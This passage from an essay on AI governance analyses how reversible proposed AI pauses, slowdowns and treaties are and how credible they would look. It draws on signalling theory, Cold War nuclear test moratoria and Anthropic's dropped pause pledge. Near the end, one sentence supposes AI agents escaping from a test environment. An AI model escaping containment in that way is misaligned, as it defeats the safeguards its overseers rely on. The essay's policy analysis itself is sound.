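If one government accused the other of cheating, inspectors could have ten days to report, and the accuser could resume on day 14 unless it withdrew the complaint. Its companies would be back at full speed about six weeks after the complaint if they had kept their hedges, which a government could make a condition of taking part.

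### How existing proposals would end

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (Centre for the Governance of AI, 2023) proposes that if one AI company's model fails tests for dangerous abilities, that company and its competitors should all stop work on similar models. The pause would have no end date. Companies would resume after reaching a safety threshold, which the paper suggests setting higher than the one that triggered the pause. The model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

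The scheme has four versions, which differ in who decides whether a company may resume. Each company decides for itself if the pause is voluntary, and the companies decide together if they have signed an agreement. In the other two versions, either an auditor that tests everyone's models or a regulator decides. Alaga and Schuett expect that, unless something binds them, the other companies will want to resume before the one whose model failed. They prefer the auditor or the regulator, and warn that a joint decision by competitors might break antitrust law. An outside judge makes the pause harder to abandon, but a company that is ready to resume may also have to wait for permission. They also say companies should plan other work for their idle chips in advance.

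The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would last indefinitely, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, ban much AI research, and monitor every cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Its members would hold a review conference every three years. Possible conditions for lifting the limits include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. Changing the treaty would require consensus in its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so either country could block an end to the limits.

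A country could leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack its data centers. The restraint would therefore be close to irreversible for a country acting alone. The members could restart development together much more easily, because they would still have their chips and could use them to run existing models. But their researchers would be out of practice, since the treaty would ban the work that keeps their skills current.

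A phased slowdown would be the easiest of these proposals to undo. The LessWrong essay *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests that companies agree on a minimum interval between major releases and lengthen it by about two weeks each time, up to a ceiling such as 12 weeks. A company that now releases a model every six weeks would wait eight, 10 and then 12 weeks, so its next three models would take 30 weeks instead of 18. If a company outside the agreement raced ahead, the members could shorten the intervals again without having to restart any paused projects.

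Outsiders could easily check compliance from release dates. But the companies could keep training and use unreleased models to build the next ones, so the scheme would do little to reduce the dangers of AI that automates AI research.

### Do hedges make it easier to cheat?

The main objection to hedges is that they prepare both sides to break the agreement. A country with stored chips, reserved power and a team on call can break out (abandon the limits and race ahead) much faster than one that has given them up. Scher and colleagues consider a version of this objection to their proposed treaty. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would leave others plenty of time to intervene. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI safely, and they rely on inspections and enforcement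 to stop a breakout.

One reply is that hedges also speed up the honest side's response to cheating. Suppose a cheater needs six months of full-speed work to gain a decisive lead, and inspectors notice four months after it starts preparing. If both sides take four months to restart, the cheater finishes in month ten and the honest side is back at work in month eight. If hedges cut both restart times to one month, the cheater finishes in month seven and the honest side is back at work in month five. The honest side has two months to spare in both cases.

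Faster responses can also make an agreement last longer. In Gan's example, the agreement holds until month 18.9 if a country can respond to cheating at once, but the same figures imply that it holds only until about month 11 if the country needs two months to restart. If both countries do verifiably matching amounts of safety research, the agreement lasts until month 25.5, which is another reason to keep staff on safety work. But Gan assumes that the cheater can always start immediately, so the model includes the benefits of hedges and leaves out most of their danger.

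That danger is greatest when inspectors rely on seeing the preparations. Months of rack deliveries to an empty building are hard to hide, but if the chips are already installed, inspectors may have no warning until training has begun. If hedging delays detection in the example from month four to month seven, the cheater finishes before the other side restarts.

Negotiators can reduce this danger by choosing hedges that are hard to use secretly. A cheater can do little with a power contract that inspectors can't see, and researchers doing safety work in the open are hard to reassign without anybody noticing. The stored chips are more dangerous, so the company should keep them in a declared warehouse, away from the data center, with inspectors' seals on the doors. Installing them would still take two months, and breaking the seals would alert the other side at the start.

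The history of nuclear testing gives some support to open hedges. In 1961 the Soviet Union gained by secretly preparing to test while the United States was less ready. After 1963, the United States openly kept its test sites ready for 30 years, and the ban held. This is limited evidence for AI, because other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from thousands of miles away but might not detect a training run in a building they had never inspected.

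## Does a restraint that is easy to undo still persuade a rival?

A country that can restart quickly gives its rival a reason to doubt its restraint. If a government can end its slowdown next week at almost no loss, the rival can't tell whether that government wants both sides to slow down or only hopes the rival will slow down first. A government that tore down its data centers would be easier to believe, but it would be left without them if the rival kept racing.

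### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for two mistrustful countries to start reducing tension without a treaty, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One country makes a small concession and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other does, the next concession can be riskier. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's rules. The country should announce each step publicly in advance, as part of a deliberate policy, and should vary the steps, from science and trade to disarmament. It should continue them for a considerable time, even if the rival doesn't respond at once.

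A concession that ends after a week gives a rival too little time to respond, which limits how reversible a concession can be. Osgood proposed starting with small concessions to limit the danger. But a country that secretly plans to race can also make small concessions, so they may not persuade a rival.

### Which steps a rival can believe

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make their word believable. They can sink costs by spending money they can't recover, for example on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring they will suffer if they break their word, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

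A pause in AI training fits neither description well, since the developer pays for it month by month. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls such payments installment costs. If the payer can stop at any time, the rival has to guess how long the payments will last, so the payer may need a public promise as well. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely an invented country was to carry out a threat. A small installment cost made the threat no more believable than no cost at all, but a large one did. (They were judging threats of war, and officials judging a promise of restraint may react differently.)

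Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that countries can build trust by taking risks for the sake of cooperation, if trustworthy countries are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take those risks.

In this example, two countries are considering a full slowdown. A sincere country values a shared slowdown at 100, and racing while the other holds back at 50. An insincere country values a shared slowdown at 50, and racing while the other holds back at 100. Both kinds of country value a race between them at 0 and holding back alone at −50. These payoffs are in the same proportions as in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020), a laboratory test of Kydd's model. Each country thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is sincere.

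They start with a trial slowdown at half the stakes. A sincere country will join the full slowdown only with a rival that held back in the trial. If it holds back itself, it has a 20% chance of getting 50 in the trial and 100 afterwards, and an 80% chance of losing 25:

0.2 × 150 − 0.8 × 25 = 10.

If it races in the trial, it gets only 0.2 × 25 = 5, so it holds back. An insincere country that holds back can get 25 in the trial and then 100 by betraying its partner in the full slowdown:

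0.2 × 125 − 0.8 × 25 = 5.

Racing immediately gives it 0.2 × 50 = 10, so it races, and the trial exposes it. Other sizes of trial work less well.

| Stakes of the trial | Sincere country: hold back | Sincere country: race | Insincere country: hold back | Insincere country: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the full slowdown | 16 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | −4 | 16 |

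In the 20% trial, an insincere country also holds back, because it gives up so little by pretending. In the 80% trial, even a sincere country races. Holding back proves sincerity only if the stakes are between 40% and about 67%.

Now suppose the half-size trial is easier to undo, so that a country that sees its rival racing can resume soon enough to halve its own loss and the rival's gain. An insincere country then gets 15 from holding back and 5 from racing, so it holds back to appear sincere, and its rival learns nothing from the trial. This happens once a country can recover more than about a sixth of its loss. The countries can fix this by raising the stakes. If they can recover half of any loss, the trial works when its stakes are at least as high as those of the full slowdown. So a restraint that is easy to undo can still persuade a rival, but it has to put more at risk while it lasts.

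In theory, some size of trial works however little the countries trust each other. But if there is only a 5% chance that the other side is sincere, the trial's stakes have to be between 10% and about 11%, and nobody could judge them that precisely.

In Yoder and Haynes' experiment, 321 people, mostly students, played a game like this for money. As the theory predicts, trials with middling stakes produced the most cooperation. Sincere players made up less than 60% of those who held back at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. But when players knew there was only a one-in-three chance of meeting a sincere partner, pairs of sincere players failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at middling stakes.

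### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, told an American envoy that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production five days after the speech. The two countries agreed on a hotline within ten days of the speech, and on 25 July negotiators initialled a treaty against atmospheric tests.

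Kennedy's pledge gave up little and was easy to reverse. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and it went on testing underground. The State Department's *Memorandum of Decisions, June 19* (1963) records a secret meeting held eight days after the pledge. Officials agreed that preparations for more atmospheric tests could continue quietly, with a naval airport project as cover for the work on Johnston Island. They also tentatively postponed underground tests of 50 kilotons or more until September to protect the test-ban talks.

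Kennedy made his pledge a little harder to reverse by announcing it in public. He took some criticism for the speech, which one newspaper called an "appeasement cue", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But the speech also announced that talks would soon begin in Moscow, so we can't credit the Soviet response to the pledge alone. Khrushchev also had his own reasons, including the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and a worsening quarrel with China.

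Kennedy had tried a similar step in January, during an earlier round of talks. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963), he put off underground tests and said that the country was ready to resume them at any time. The talks stalled over inspections, and the tests resumed in February. Both steps were easy to reverse, but by the summer the Soviet Union was willing to sign a treaty that left out underground tests, which removed the dispute over inspections. Khrushchev's aims probably mattered more than how convincing Kennedy was.

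Supporters of GRIT often cite 1963 as a success, but McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he hadn't heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. By autumn, the exchange of concessions had slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching election year.

### Gorbachev's moratorium of 1985 to 1987

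The Soviet Union stopped all nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer as propaganda. In December Gorbachev said he would also welcome American inspectors, and the administration "began listening", according to Time. It still refused to stop testing. Gorbachev kept extending the halt, finally to 1 January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

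Gorbachev gave up far more with his moratorium than Kennedy did with his pledge. The United States carried out 23 tests while the Soviet Union carried out none, according to *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), a secret memo by Soviet leaders published in translation by the Wilson Center. They warned that holding back any longer might harm Soviet security. They planned to resume only after the first American test of 1987, and to offer to stop again whenever the United States did. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February.

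A step that requires sacrifice can show a rival what you want without making the rival want the same thing. In March 1986 the White House said that more American nuclear tests would be necessary in the near future, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. The administration wanted the tests to develop new weapons and check old ones, so it would probably have kept testing even if it had trusted Gorbachev completely.

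The moratorium was also useful as propaganda, which made it less convincing, because an insincere government might have stopped testing for the same reason. Analysts at FBIS (1986), the American government's service for monitoring foreign broadcasts, thought the August extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in the West. The Soviet memo itself describes the moratorium's great importance as political.

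*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) studies three Cold War attempts at nuclear cooperation and advises officials to avoid negotiating in public, where each side is tempted to blame the other for failure. This advice is a problem for Osgood's rule about public announcements. McDonnell also finds that cooperation lasts longer when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders look years ahead, and cheating is hard to hide.

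Gorbachev's later concessions were harder to take back. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and Soviet forces began leaving Eastern Europe the next year. Those steps reassured Western governments more than the test moratorium had, because a country planning an attack would not have taken them.

### Disarmament that nobody can reverse

Nuclear disarmament negotiators have tried to make reversal as hard as possible. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed at their review conference to apply a "principle of irreversibility" to disarmament, and they repeated the commitment in 2010. Neither agreement defined irreversibility. The verification specialists Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo concluded that it could only mean making rearmament costly and difficult.

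A state can make its restraint more convincing by choosing steps that would take a long time to undo, preferably with inspectors watching. After South Africa gave up its bombs, inspectors watched it fill its nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari with concrete in 1993. South Africa could drill new shafts, but not quickly or secretly. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel that American power stations then burned. It could enrich more uranium, but it would have to start from the beginning.

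A disposal method that looks reversible can give a rival grounds for complaint. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The United States later decided to dilute and bury its share instead of making it into reactor fuel. President Putin objected in 2016 that the Americans could recover the buried plutonium, and suspended the agreement that October. Relations were already bad over Ukraine and Syria, so the burial plan was at most part of the reason for the suspension.

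Destroying chips would be a similar and convincing step in AI. But the company leaders who called for pacing in 2026 want to go on building more capable AI once it is safe enough, which an irreversible restraint would prevent.

### Anthropic's dropped promise

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued. Four months later it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

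The promise bound Anthropic only weakly. It was easy to keep until the company had to pause, and Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. The main penalty for doing so was damage to its reputation, which doesn't seem to have been severe, since the company has kept growing very fast. Rivals now have more reason to discount such promises from any company.

Anthropic had also promised more than Kennedy did. Kennedy's pledge would have lapsed as soon as another country tested. Anthropic's 2023 promise made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. In October 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Neither exception covered ordinary competition, which could make a pause expensive enough for Anthropic to want to abandon the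 promise. A promise to pause for as long as the other leading companies do would be easier to keep, and so easier to believe, but it would not slow any company down on its own.

Companies that ask governments to slow the industry can also be asked why they don't slow down before a law requires it. Employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* answered that competition is too intense for any company to slow alone. That may be true, but an insincere company would give the same answer, because it too would like a law that held back its competitors. A rival therefore learns very little from a company that asks for a law while working at full speed. Carlsmith adds that in a stag hunt, assuming the other side will race can be self-fulfilling, and that showing a credible willingness to hold back makes cooperation more likely.

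Such signals matter only in some circumstances. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two countries that can either race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both care more about winning, they race. Trust decides the outcome only between these extremes, when each would pause if it expected the other to. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the country behind uses the pause to overtake it. Reassuring that country about the leader's intentions would only make racing more attractive to it.

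A pause might still change a rival's view of the danger. The leading developer has seen the most capable models, so giving up part of its lead would be some evidence that it is really worried. The Chinese experts who saw the American debate as a way of containing China would find this harder to dismiss than an essay.

### Cheap pauses and costly ones

Suppose one company keeps a finished model off the market for six weeks but uses it for its own research, while another stops its largest training run for six weeks. Either could reverse its decision in a day. The company that withholds its model loses some sales and may get good publicity in return, so an insincere company might do the same. The company that stops training loses up to six weeks of progress. It has more to lose if its rivals keep going, so its restraint is better evidence that it wants them to slow down too.

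The reason for a pause also matters. A company that stops training because its agents escaped from a test environment would have to repair its safeguards even if it didn't care about a general slowdown. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run is better evidence of willingness to slow down, because no incident forced it.

A restraint can persuade a rival only if the rival can see it, and a stopped training run is much harder to see than a withheld release. A company could let outside evaluators confirm that it has stopped training, which would make the pause more convincing without making it any harder to end.

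Carlsmith's illustrative numbers show how much persuasiveness is worth giving up for reversibility. Suppose that a permanent restraint has a 30% chance of bringing the rival along. On average it cuts the risk of extinction by

0.3 × 40 − 0.7 × 10 = 5 points.

If the country could recover half of its loss, a reversible restraint with a 22% chance that the rival follows would do as well as an irreversible one with a 30% chance. The reversible version is therefore better unless it lowers the chance below 22%.
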